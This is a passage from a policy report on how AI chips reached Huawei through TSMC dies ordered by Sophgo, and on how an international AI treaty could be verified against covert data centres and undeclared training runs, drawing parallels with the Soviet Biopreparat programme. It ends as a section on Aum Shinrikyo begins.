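The Megaspeed investigation concerns where finished servers went after delivery. Controls can also fail earlier, in the factory that makes the chips. TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by other companies. It prints many copies of a design on a round wafer of silicon and cuts the wafer into rectangular pieces called dies. A finished AI processor contains one or more dies, usually with memory beside them. American officials say that more than two million of TSMC's dies ended up with Huawei, the Chinese phone and telecoms company, which TSMC has been barred from supplying since September 2020.

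### A TSMC die inside a Huawei processor

In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart an Ascend 910B, Huawei's AI processor, and found a TSMC die. The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, according to two unnamed people quoted in a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2025).

TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo. It said it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020 and had itself alerted the Commerce Department (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*). Sophgo said it had never had a business relationship with Huawei, direct or indirect (Clarke, *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*), and sent TSMC a report meant to clear itself (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*). Neither company explained how the die got into Huawei's processor, and the American authorities have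 not published an account of it.

At first this sounded like a failed attempt, because Tom's Hardware reported that TSMC had cancelled the order after the 910B's likeness to an older Huawei processor, the Ascend 910, raised an alarm in Taiwan. If that report was right, the alarm came very late.

### Two to three million dies

Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that Huawei had obtained more than two million dies made by TSMC, according to the think tank's report *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Lennart Heim, then at RAND, estimated nearly three million, and SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, puts the number above 2.9 million. In an earlier article, SemiAnalysis had mentioned only "thousands" of wafers and called the volume relatively low. But about 80 dies of this size fit on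 a wafer, so two million would have taken 25,000 wafers even with no defects.

Huawei's later processor, the Ascend 910C, contains two of these dies. CSIS's industry sources say about a quarter of the processors fail when the dies and memory are put together. DeepSeek's engineers reportedly found that a 910C has about 60 percent of an H100's performance at inference (running a trained model). The table applies these figures to the low and high estimates.

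| | 2 million dies | 2.9 million dies |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers, if every die works | 25,000 | 36,250 |
| Ascend 910Cs, before losses | 1 million | 1.45 million |
| Ascend 910Cs that work | 750,000 | 1.09 million |
| H100s that could do the same inference work | 450,000 | 650,000 |

Even the lower figure is more than three times the 140,000 chips in Grunewald and Fist's middle estimate of smuggling in 2024. Comparing chip counts somewhat overstates Huawei's gain, because DeepSeek reportedly found the Ascend chips unattractive for training. Still, a single customer account at TSMC may have given China more computing power than all the smuggling in 2024.

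Buying dies from TSMC was also much cheaper than buying Nvidia chips. TSMC might face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the sales, so the sales must have come to at least $500 million, or about $170 for each of the 2.9 million dies. Hsu paid around $23,000 for each Nvidia chip. A die still needs memory and assembly, but most of the difference comes from buying from Nvidia instead of the factory.

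Huawei also had to look abroad for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that AI processors use. Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei had stockpiled at least a year's supply, mostly from Samsung and possibly through shell companies. It had time to do so because the American plan to restrict HBM sales leaked in August 2024, four months before the restrictions began.

Huawei's stock of TSMC dies could have covered all its Ascend production in 2024 and 2025, although it also used dies from SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer. SemiAnalysis put Huawei's output at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs, which have two dies each. If the rest had one die each, the two years required about two million dies, or 2.6 million if a quarter were wasted. In October 2025 TechInsights was still finding TSMC dies, along with Samsung and SK Hynix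 memory, in 910Cs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Those parts could easily have come from stockpiles, so they do not show that deliveries continued.

### Why the order looked ordinary

Unlike Hsu's company, which had almost no assets and no obvious use for 2,400 AI chips, Sophgo was a real chip designer. It made AI chips for tasks such as video analysis and apparently had links to Bitmain, a large maker of cryptocurrency-mining machines, according to heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*. The article argued that any dealings with Huawei would be surprising, because Bitmain depended on TSMC and would be badly hurt by losing it. Sophgo was also not on the American blacklist.

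TSMC asks customers for detailed documents on what a chip is for and turns away many Chinese applicants, people in the industry told DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication. But a small designer that cannot open an account may go through a design-service company, which puts another firm between TSMC and the end user. TSMC says in an annual report that it "inherently lacks visibility regarding the downstream use or user of final ...", as quoted in AleksandarK's *TSMC Can't Track Where Its Chips End Up, Annual Report Admits*.

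American regulators accept part of this defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists reasons why a foundry may not be able to tell what it is making. A customer can understate a chip's performance. The contract may forbid the foundry from analysing the design file, and performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. Another company may do the packaging, the step that joins dies and memory into a finished chip, so a die that looks harmless can become part of a controlled product.

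The official threshold for suspicion was also too high. Since October 2023, BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors, which its guidance had not covered, could exceed the performance limit.

### Clues in the design

TSMC nevertheless had some evidence of its own in the size of the die, which is about 666 square millimetres. A phone processor is usually little more than 100 square millimetres, and a mining chip is smaller still. Very large dies are expensive and prone to defects, so designers use them mainly when they need enormous computing power.

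According to the research institute Epoch AI, HBM requires a very wide connection to the die beside it, with thousands of tiny wires. A die with that connection is probably meant for AI or a supercomputer. An engineer allowed to study the layout could have recognised the connection without knowing anything about the customer.

The quantity was also odd. Nvidia reportedly shipped about a million H20s, its reduced-performance chip for the Chinese market, to China in 2024. A video-analysis company that wanted two or three times as many large dies, even over several years, should have been able to name the buyers. A link to Bitmain might have explained the number, since cryptocurrency-mining firms order chips in vast quantities, but those firms don't order chips this large.

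Only the similarity to the Ascend 910 pointed to Huawei in particular. TSMC had made that processor until 2020 and presumably still had the design. A foundry could routinely compare new orders for large dies with designs from customers that have since been blacklisted, if its contracts permit.

However, TSMC could have refused the order without knowing about Huawei. Heim told Reuters that the design was evidently for AI and that TSMC should not have made it for any company headquartered in China. On that view, the name on the order was enough reason to refuse it, and the false or missing information about the end user mattered less than in Hsu's case.

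TechInsights needed only a finished processor and a laboratory to make the discovery, without access to China or to anyone's records. Regulators could buy and open new Chinese processors as soon as they go on sale. This cannot recover dies already delivered, but it could help regulators close a supply route while orders are still being filled.

### Tighter rules for foundries

In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping China advanced chips that could be used for AI. In January 2025 BIS blacklisted 16 companies connected with Sophgo, 14 in China and two in Singapore. It also began requiring foundries to presume that certain advanced chips were controlled, wherever they were going, unless an approved designer or packaging company vouched for them or the designer met set criteria. BIS based its tests on the manufacturing process, which a foundry knows, and the number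 of transistors, which it can check with the packaging company. Both are easier to verify than performance.

CSIS expected this to shut Huawei out of TSMC, but warned that an approved designer might be tempted to order chips on Huawei's behalf. A list of trusted companies makes each listed company more valuable to a buyer that needs someone else to order for it.

BIS tightened the presumption in November 2026, in the same rule that restricts remote access. Designers with Chinese parent companies can no longer rebut it unless BIS has approved or authorised them, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026). The presumption covers manufacturing processes up to about ten years old, which also produce chips for phones, televisions and cars. TSMC has reportedly held back several shipments, including some for designers outside China, while it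 checks them, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*. TSMC has not confirmed this.

It is still unclear whether TSMC will pay a penalty. Reuters found no public action against the company as of April 2025, and no settlement appears to have followed. Fines of $1 billion or more are rare in this field. Seagate, an American hard disk maker, paid $300 million in 2023 for selling Huawei more than $1.1 billion worth of drives.

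### What a state gains by never accepting the rule

China never agreed to the controls, so Huawei can sell its Ascend chips openly, and no foreign inspector has a right to ask where the dies came from. Huawei has to conceal only the foreign side of the transaction.

Huawei is a national champion, a company that a government favours as its leader in an industry. Its revenue in 2024 was nearly $120 billion, so $500 million worth of dies would have been less than half a percent of that. It could afford to buy years of supply in advance, which few smugglers' customers can do. Industry sources told CSIS that Huawei also has enough influence with the government and SMIC to limit its Chinese competitors' access to factory capacity.

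Government policy also creates customers for such a company, whereas a broker has to find a buyer for every shipment. Before 2020, the Communist Party's central office ordered government agencies and many state-owned firms to replace foreign technology within three years. Huawei was preparing to sell them AI chips when the United States cut it off from TSMC, and Nvidia got much of the business instead.

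Buyers who stay in China are also beyond the reach of American police. Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, in 2018 at the request of the United States, which accused her of misleading a bank about business in Iran. She went home in 2021 under a deal with prosecutors. The threat of arrest abroad can inconvenience executives, but it does not remove chips from Chinese data centres.

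China's own chip industry is a second source. In late 2024, according to CSIS's sources, SMIC could process about 20,000 wafers a month with its most advanced technology, and only about 16 of the 80 Ascend dies on a wafer were fully functional. At that rate, two million such dies would have taken more than six months of SMIC's entire advanced output, and 2.9 million would have taken about nine months. SMIC was using most of that capacity for phone processors, so the dies from Taiwan gave Huawei time to develop production at home.

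That second source is slow to grow because SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon, and lacks American tools for inspecting wafers for defects. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the controls now force Chinese designers to make their advanced AI chips in China. These bottlenecks therefore matter more than they did when TSMC was available. But even if enforcers closed every foreign route, China could still make chips at home, so controls can at most delay such a state.

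### State direction, tolerance and private demand

A chip can reach China because Chinese officials ordered or paid for it, because they knew about the trade and did not stop it, or because a company wanted it for its own business. The shipments may look identical in all three cases. American officials often attribute the trade to the Chinese state, but the public evidence for that is uneven.

The Bureau of Industry and Security said when it announced the blacklisting that Sophgo and other companies were acting "at the behest of Beijing", but nobody has published an instruction from Beijing to Sophgo. The bureau's legal notice, *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), is more specific and more cautious. It says that the companies supply Chinese public security agencies, contribute to chips that advance China's weapons programmes, and "pose a risk of diversion to Huawei", but not that they delivered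 anything to Huawei. A committee of officials can list a company by majority vote if it has reasonable cause for concern, a much lower standard than a criminal court's.

The allegation that Lui sold chips to the Chinese government is still untested. The army-linked university that bought H200s in October 2026 is a public institution, so its purchase is better evidence of state use. But universities buy equipment for their own research, so the purchase does not prove that the army or a ministry ordered it.

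For Huawei itself, the evidence of state support is strong. In February 2025 its founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies. The companies aimed to make China more than 70 percent self-sufficient across the chip industry by 2028. Ren and Xi shared a goal, but Huawei also had a commercial reason to seek TSMC's dies even without an order from Xi, because it could sell processors made with them.

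It is easier to show that China tolerates the smuggling. Breaking American export rules is not a crime there, and the repair shops in Shenzhen that handle hundreds of restricted chips a month do not appear to be hiding from the police. China can stop chips when it wants to, as it did when it kept licensed H200s waiting in Hong Kong to protect domestic suppliers. Smuggled Blackwells therefore arrive at least partly because China chooses to let them in, although smugglers do disguise their cargo.

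Those H200s also show that private demand can conflict with state policy. By the end of 2025, Chinese technology companies had ordered more than two million of them for 2026, at about $27,000 each, before Beijing had approved any shipments, according to Asia Financial's *TSMC, Korean Firms 'Can Send Chipmaking Tools to China Plants'*. These orders, worth about $54 billion, were for a foreign product that the government wanted companies to do without. CSIS recounts that The Information found almost no demand for large-scale smuggling while Nvidia could still legally sell China chips nearly as good as its best. Companies turned to smugglers when the legal supply ended, which suggests that most of them just wanted computing power.

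On the public evidence, state tolerance and private demand explain most of the trade, while Huawei's purchases also had active state support. Licensed sales can draw ordinary companies away from smugglers, but they do little to stop Huawei, which wants to replace Nvidia rather than buy from it. If officials direct some purchases, blacklisting one intermediary will only lead them to find another. The Edge Malaysia reports that the Commerce Department had already listed other companies in what the department regards as Huawei's "shadow network" before it listed Sophgo.

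### Huawei's conviction in November 2026

On 24 November 2026 a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted Huawei on 10 of 12 counts. The charges covered theft of trade secrets from American technology companies, business in Iran and North Korea despite American sanctions, and false statements to banks and officials. The trial did not concern AI chips, Sophgo or TSMC. The jury acquitted Huawei of racketeering conspiracy, the most serious charge, and of conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*.

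Three Huawei subsidiaries were convicted with the company, according to IBTimes UK's *Tech Giant Huawei Convicted of Conspiring to Steal Trade Secrets*. Huawei says it will appeal. Its lawyer argued that prosecutors had turned isolated acts by a few of its more than 200,000 employees into a grand conspiracy. The court is due to sentence the company on 14 September 2027.

The verdict makes Huawei's assurances harder to trust, but it is not evidence about the dies. It better illustrates how slowly criminal law works against a national champion. Prosecutors announced the charges in January 2019, nearly eight years before the verdict, and no individual stood trial. Meanwhile, Huawei became China's leading designer of AI chips. A fine of billions of dollars would hurt the company, but it would come long after Huawei had obtained what it needed from TSMC.

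### China's case against the controls

Chinese officials responded to the Huawei prosecution by accusing the United States of "economic bullying" and of using national security as a pretext to oppress Chinese companies. China makes much the same objection to the chip controls. In December 2022 it filed a complaint against them at the World Trade Organization (WTO), arguing that they broke trade rules and served to protect American dominance. The United States replied that the WTO should not judge national security matters.

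China's argument is strongest on jurisdiction. TSMC made the dies in Taiwan, where breaking American export rules is not a crime, for a Chinese customer. The United States claims authority over the dies because TSMC's machines contain American technology. It argues that a foundry that uses American tools accepts the conditions attached to them. TSMC says it complies with those conditions, but China never accepted them.

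Besides refusing to help, China has warned companies against complying with American controls. In May 2025 BIS told companies around the world that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American rules, because Huawei had probably obtained them unlawfully. China's commerce ministry replied that anybody who carried out the American measures might be breaking Chinese sanctions law. A company that operates in both countries may therefore have to choose which government to disobey, and staff in its Chinese office take a legal risk if they give records to an investigator.

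## A state that breaks an agreement it has signed: Biopreparat and the hidden data centre

A state that signs an agreement and then secretly breaks it has partners who are entitled to ask questions. China is in a different position because it never accepted the American chip controls. No AI treaty exists yet, so the closest documented parallel is the Soviet biological weapons programme, much of which ran inside an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

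### A weapons programme inside a drug manufacturer

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975, with the Soviet Union as a member from the start. It forbids members to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

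The Soviet government founded Biopreparat around 1974, two years after it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The organisation's official purpose was to make vaccines, antibiotics and other medicines, and it did make them. Ken Alibek, who became its first deputy director, writes in *Biohazard* (1999) that it employed more than 30,000 people at about 40 sites. He estimates that the whole biological weapons programme, including the army's laboratories, employed about 60,000. These are one insider's figures, but Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe a programme of similar size in their history, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012).

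Biopreparat's civilian work was good cover because a fermentation tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. Only a small group knew the programme's full purpose. Biopreparat told outsiders that its work was medical, and it told many employees that they were working on defences against a foreign attack.

Other governments had suspicions but could not prove them. In April 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected an accident at an army laboratory, but some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. The question stayed open until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. In 1994, a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson reported in *Science* that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind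 of the laboratory on the same day.

The accident implicated the army but revealed little about Biopreparat. Then, in October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris. He told British intelligence that the programme was far larger than they had suspected. Alibek, who left for the United States in 1992, could describe the programme as one of its former senior officials.

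### Why the visits did not settle the matter

Britain and the United States complained privately to Moscow in May 1990, and their experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Alibek, who helped prepare for the visits, describes how his colleagues used those eight months to remove incriminating equipment and rehearse what staff would say.

The visitors still found a chamber at Obolensk, south of Moscow, that looked suitable for testing explosive devices. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, a junior employee told the British inspector David Kelly that the institute worked on smallpox. The employee's superiors quickly denied it. An international arrangement allowed only two laboratories, one in Moscow and one in Atlanta, to hold the virus.

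None of this proved a violation, because the convention allows research on defences and the hosts said they were doing that. The visitors could see that the sites had far more capacity than a defensive programme needed, but they could not tell from an empty fermentation tank what its owner planned to grow in it.

In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on further visits to one another's sites. The arrangement broke down within a few years, partly because Russia would not open its army laboratories. The US State Department still maintains that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme.

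Alibek writes that he believed the United States also had a secret programme until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found none. A state that assumes its partners are cheating has a reason to cheat too, and the United States and China would both enter an AI treaty with that assumption about each other.

### Two ways to break an AI treaty

A state could break a limit on AI training by building a data centre and not declaring it, or by doing forbidden work in one that inspectors know about. To find an undeclared data centre, or covert facility, inspectors mostly have to find its chips. Misuse of a declared data centre is closer to what Biopreparat did, since inspectors know where the equipment is and have to establish what it is being used for.

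Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), most of them at RAND, propose six largely independent layers of verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that sample the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence services. In principle each layer could detect both kinds of violation. The paper treats satellite images, site inspections and suppliers' records as supplements, because a determined state could get around each of them.

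A verification system is only as strong as its weakest part, so perfect monitoring of declared data centres would encourage a cheating state to build an undeclared one.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes an opponent willing to spend billions of dollars on deception. It suggests that verification should aim to make a violation at least a hundred times more costly, for instance by making a forbidden training run take a hundred times as long. Aaron Scher also co-wrote the draft treaty that would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP.

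### Finding a data centre that nobody declared

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking the chips rather than searching for hidden data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips, while the world has tens of thousands of data centres, most without such chips. Inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory, then use cameras and random counts to check that it stays where its owner says it is. The draft treaty would give governments 120 days to register every group of chips larger than 16 H100s and require them to update the register every 90 days.

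The largest gap is the stock of existing chips. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped between 1.5 and 2 million H100s in 2024. If a register missed one percent of two million chips, 20,000 would be unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, which also has Huawei's processors. A state with its own chip factories could also divert chips before anybody records them, so inspectors would have to be inside the factories.

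Suppliers' records can help trace chips sold before the treaty. Nvidia, server builders and distributors know whom they sold to, and the makers of cooling and electrical equipment have their own records. But under the draft, foreign inspectors would see only samples of the sales data. The Hsu and Sophgo cases also show that a sales record can reveal little about who ends up with a chip.

Satellites and electricity data can suggest where to look, since a large data centre gives off heat and needs a substation and high-voltage lines. These methods are much weaker for smaller sites. The table shows how Scher and colleagues rate each method when one country checks another.

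| Method | What it can observe | What limits it | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply records | Who bought chips and equipment | Intermediaries, purchases before the treaty | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Satellite and aerial images | Buildings, substations, heat | Ordinary sites that look alike | Very useful | Somewhat useful | Not useful |
| Electricity monitoring | Unusually high demand | Other heavy users, private power supplies | Very useful | Not useful | Not useful |
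| Inspections | Whether chips are in the building | Someone must first suspect the site | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Interviews and human intelligence | Plans, purpose, hidden sites | Secrecy, loyalty, rehearsed answers | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful |
| Whistleblowers | The same, from inside | Fear, and how few people know | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |

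Inspectors can easily recognise a data centre once they are inside, but getting in may be harder. Under the draft, an Executive Council made up at first of the United States and China approves challenge inspections (visits to a suspected site at another member's request). The council's active decisions require consensus. If that rule covers these approvals, either country could block an inspection on its own territory, much as the Soviet Union could have blocked a complaint in the Security Council.

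### What 10,000 chips would look like

If a state hid 10,000 H100s, they would reach the draft treaty's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days and the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29, on the assumptions used earlier for speed and utilisation. Scher and colleagues give 1.2 days for the ban threshold because they assume each chip does about two and a half times as much useful work. At $35,000 each, the chips would cost $350 million.

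At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the site would draw

10,000 × 1.4 kW = 14 MW.

Scher and Thiergart's figures are slightly lower. They calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and consider this too little to give away a secret site. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need about 12 megawatts. An investigator could detect the larger load more easily, but 12 to 14 megawatts is still modest by industrial standards.

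The building could also be small. Ten thousand chips fill 1,250 servers, which fit in about 313 cabinets at four servers each. At three square metres per cabinet, the computers would need about 940 square metres of floor, less than many supermarkets. The cooling and electrical equipment would take up more space and would be easier to see from above.

Many ordinary sites use this much electricity. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity. A desalination plant producing drinking water for roughly half a million people would draw 14 megawatts if it used 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre. A large car factory can use a similar amount over a year, but its demand usually falls when the production lines stop, while a training run continues day and night.

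Scher and colleagues also suggest inspecting aluminium smelters, but these are a better match for much larger data centres. A typical smelter draws hundreds of megawatts, enough to power several hundred thousand chips.

A cryptocurrency mine may be the closest match to an AI data centre. It draws steady power, needs similar cooling and is full of computers. But its owner can easily prove what it does. Baker and colleagues note that anybody can check mining results quickly and with near certainty, without repeating the work. A site that claimed to be a mine but could not show the corresponding output would warrant an inspection.

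Electricity data is therefore more useful for listing sites to inspect than for identifying a secret data centre. This largely reconciles the two papers. Scher and colleagues rate electricity monitoring highly at 10,000 chips because they expect inspections to follow, while Scher and Thiergart warn against relying on it alone. The list also gets longer every year because newer chips do more computing with the same electricity. Scher and Thiergart estimate that efficiency improves about 1.6 times a year, so after three years a site with the same computing capacity might need only 3.4 megawatts.

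They worry even more that a state could spread its chips across several sites. Developers are learning to train one model across distant data centres, and a state might accept a 30 percent higher cost to avoid having one conspicuous site. Tracking chips still works, at least for those on the register, because spreading them out does not reduce their number.

### How many people would know

A site this size needs few people to run it. Keeping one post filled day and night takes about five employees, so having eight engineers, technicians and guards on duty at all times would require a staff of 40. Building the model takes more people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named in published reports for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, though the core group for GPT-4 was only 85. These lists omit construction workers and most data-centre staff.

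A covert project might therefore have between 125 and 330 regular members, about a hundredth of Biopreparat's workforce. The chance that one of them would talk is hard to estimate, but the Soviet case suggests it is low. Assuming an average of 15,000 employees over 15 years, Biopreparat's staff worked about 225,000 person-years before Pasechnik defected and became the first senior insider to expose the programme to the West. Three hundred people working for three years would work 900 person-years, so at the same rate, the chance that one of them would expose the project is about 0.4 percent.

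That figure is probably too low, because most of Biopreparat's employees did not know its full purpose and could not leave the country. If only a tenth of them knew enough to expose it, the chance rises to about 4 percent. A treaty could raise it further by giving employees somebody to tell. Baker and colleagues propose regular in-person meetings between verifiers and staff, so that a government cannot easily cut off a potential whistleblower without the verifiers noticing. But staff at a covert facility would not be on the list for these meetings, so the verifiers would have to reach them through earlier employers or suppliers.

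Interviews can uncover information even when nobody intends to reveal it, as the junior employee at Vector showed. The verifiers would ask only questions agreed in advance, to protect secrets unrelated to the treaty, but this would also make the answers easier to rehearse.

Intelligence services need no permission, and according to Baker and colleagues the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies. But a service may be unable to show its evidence without exposing its source, so other members have to decide whether to believe it.

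Automation could weaken the three layers that rely on people. If AI systems take over most of the engineering, fewer people will need to know about a secret project. Baker and colleagues expect that some still will, including managers and the staff who build and maintain the data centres.

### Forbidden work inside a declared data centre

Counting the chips at a declared data centre doesn't tell inspectors what the chips are computing, because the same chips can serve customers at one time and train a forbidden model at another. The main proposal for telling the difference is compute accounting, in which the operator declares every large job. Verifiers then check that the declared jobs really happened and that together they account for nearly all the work the chips could have done.

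The verifiers could check a job by repeating randomly chosen parts of it on computers that both sides trust and comparing the results. They could also put power meters on the servers to check the total amount of computing. If the declared jobs should have taken eight hours but the chips ran at full power for twelve, the operator would have to account for the other four.

The sensors' weakness is their margin of error. If a declared data centre holds 100,000 H100s and the sensors can account for their work to within 5 percent, the work of 5,000 chips could go unexplained. Those chips would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days and 10²⁵ FLOP in two months. Baker and colleagues accept that sensors outside the chips suit agreements that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared work. In a large data centre, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is too low to leave room for it.

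Devices on the network would provide more detail by recording a random sample of the data that chips exchange and comparing it with what the declared job should produce. Encryption would make the sample useless unless the operator shared the key. Engineers would also have to redesign some of the hardware around the chips to capture all the traffic between them. Devices farther from the chips are easier to install but capture less of that traffic.

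The chips could also record their own work. A security feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, and that software could sign a record of every job. These records would give the clearest view of all, provided that the hardware can be trusted. A verifier has little reason to trust a chip that the suspected state designed or manufactured, and even companies with strong incentives to build secure products make mistakes. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind.

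A simpler idea is to restrict the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links to the outside. Training a large model across many groups normally requires them to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering text questions does not. Inspectors could check the cables and watch them with cameras, without seeing any code. The restriction would hinder lawful services that produce images or video, and it could fail if developers find ways to train with less communication.

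The draft treaty would also require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility for any training run above 10²² FLOP. The inspectors would check that the code uses only permitted techniques. This can stop a developer who declares a run that breaks the rules, but a state that intends to cheat will leave the run out of its declaration, so the inspectors still depend on compute accounting to detect it.

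All these methods could expose secrets. A model's code and weights are valuable to competitors and rival armies, and Scher and Thiergart compare their possible sensitivity to that of the location of nuclear weapons. Similar worries helped stop verification of the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft inspection system partly because it might reveal the secrets of American drug companies and defence laboratories. Baker and colleagues hope to avoid this with jointly guarded computers that would run the tests and release little more than a verdict. Nobody has yet built such a facility to the standard that two rival states would need.

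### How far the parallel with Biopreparat holds

AI is in one respect easier to verify than biological weapons work, because training a large model takes megawatts of electricity and thousands of specialised chips from a small number of factories. A dangerous biological laboratory can fit into a few rooms and use equipment that thousands of companies sell. The Soviet Union could build much of Biopreparat from ordinary industrial equipment, but few states today could make 10,000 advanced AI chips without foreign suppliers.

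Biological weapons inspectors can look for physical traces that computing does not leave. Pathologists in Sverdlovsk kept tissue from victims of the 1979 anthrax outbreak, and American scientists found several strains of anthrax in it almost 20 years later. A chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that has not, and the owner can delete the logs and move the finished model on a few storage drives. Any purchase records and electricity bills that survive show that the machines ran but not what they computed.

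Inspectors therefore lose much more by arriving late at a data centre than at a laboratory. Eight months passed between the British and American complaint and the visits of January 1991. In that time, 10,000 H100s could perform about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 80 times the amount that the draft treaty bans. The draft suggests inspectors should be able to reach any declared group of chips within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. Even that speed would help only if cameras and sensors had been recording before the inspectors arrived.

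A treaty can also define a breach more clearly for AI training than for biological weapons. Whether work violates the Biological Weapons Convention depends on its purpose, so Soviet officials could describe almost anything as defence. If a treaty limited training compute to, say, 10²⁵ FLOP, an inspector who measured a larger training run would not need to prove what the state wanted the model for. States could still dispute how to count the FLOP, but that is a narrower dispute than one about intentions.

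### The case for chips that show interference

Chips that blocked forbidden work could make verification easier, but they would have to be tamper-proof, meaning that their owners could not disable the control. This standard is very hard to meet when the owner is a state, which can spend as long as it likes on a chip and ruin hundreds of them while learning how to open one. The state may also have helped design the chip.

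A tamper-evident chip or server only has to show that somebody has interfered with it. Baker and colleagues consider this enough for secure boot, provided inspectors examine a random sample. Suppose a state has a million declared chips and secretly alters 10,000 of them. Inspectors who examine 300 at random have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip, assuming they recognise the signs. If the state altered only 1,000 chips, inspectors would have to examine about 3,000 for the same chance.

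Tamper-evidence works better against a state that has signed a treaty than against a smuggler. If the state is caught tampering, its rivals may stop restraining themselves. A smuggler has usually sold the chip by the time anyone inspects it.

The weaker standard is also easier for governments to accept. If a chip can refuse work, somebody can switch it off, and few governments would give a rival that power over their economy. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, but a seal that only records interference avoids most of the problem.

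Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Ansari cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop chips that securely meter their own work, and another four years to get enough of them into use. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could fit existing servers with a protected enclosure and a small monitoring processor sooner, after one or two years of development and about a year of production. Their preferred enclosure would destroy the chip if someone opened it, but cameras and seals that only record an intrusion are simpler.

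Tamper-evidence does not help against a covert facility, because inspectors never see the chips there. It also cannot reveal a weakness planted at the factory, because the owner can use the weakness without breaking anything. And it works only if inspectors check the chips before the state has got what it wanted from the violation. A state that can finish a forbidden model in a month may be willing to break a seal if inspectors will not discover it for six months.

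Seals also break by accident, so a state that breaks one deliberately can blame a careless technician, as the Soviet Union blamed contaminated meat. Its partners then have to decide how strongly to respond. Baker and colleagues describe a series of steps: a request for an explanation, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the chips concerned and finally partial penalties.

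Governments may prefer not to take those steps. In 1990 Britain and the United States had Pasechnik's detailed testimony but kept their complaint private while they negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev over arms and the future of Germany. A treaty could leave governments less discretion by fixing the first steps in advance. For example, a broken seal could automatically shut down the affected servers until inspectors from both sides had examined them.

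## Ideological groups: Aum Shinrikyo and volunteer training networks

Some groups break rules because their beliefs demand it. There appears to be no recorded case of such a group evading controls on AI chips, and none of the American, Taiwanese or Singaporean prosecutions described so far alleges that motive, so this section relies on parallels. The best-documented violent one is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that made nerve gas. Volunteers who train AI models together over the internet are a very different parallel. Their work is peaceful and lawful, but a strict treaty would forbid some of it.

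### Aum Shinrikyo's money and scientists

Shoko Asahara founded Aum as a yoga school in Tokyo in 1984. He later preached that a world war would soon begin and that only his followers would survive it. On 20 March 1995, members released sarin, a nerve agent, on five Tokyo subway trains, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands. Japanese courts convicted the main participants, and in July 2018 the government executed 13 members, including Asahara.

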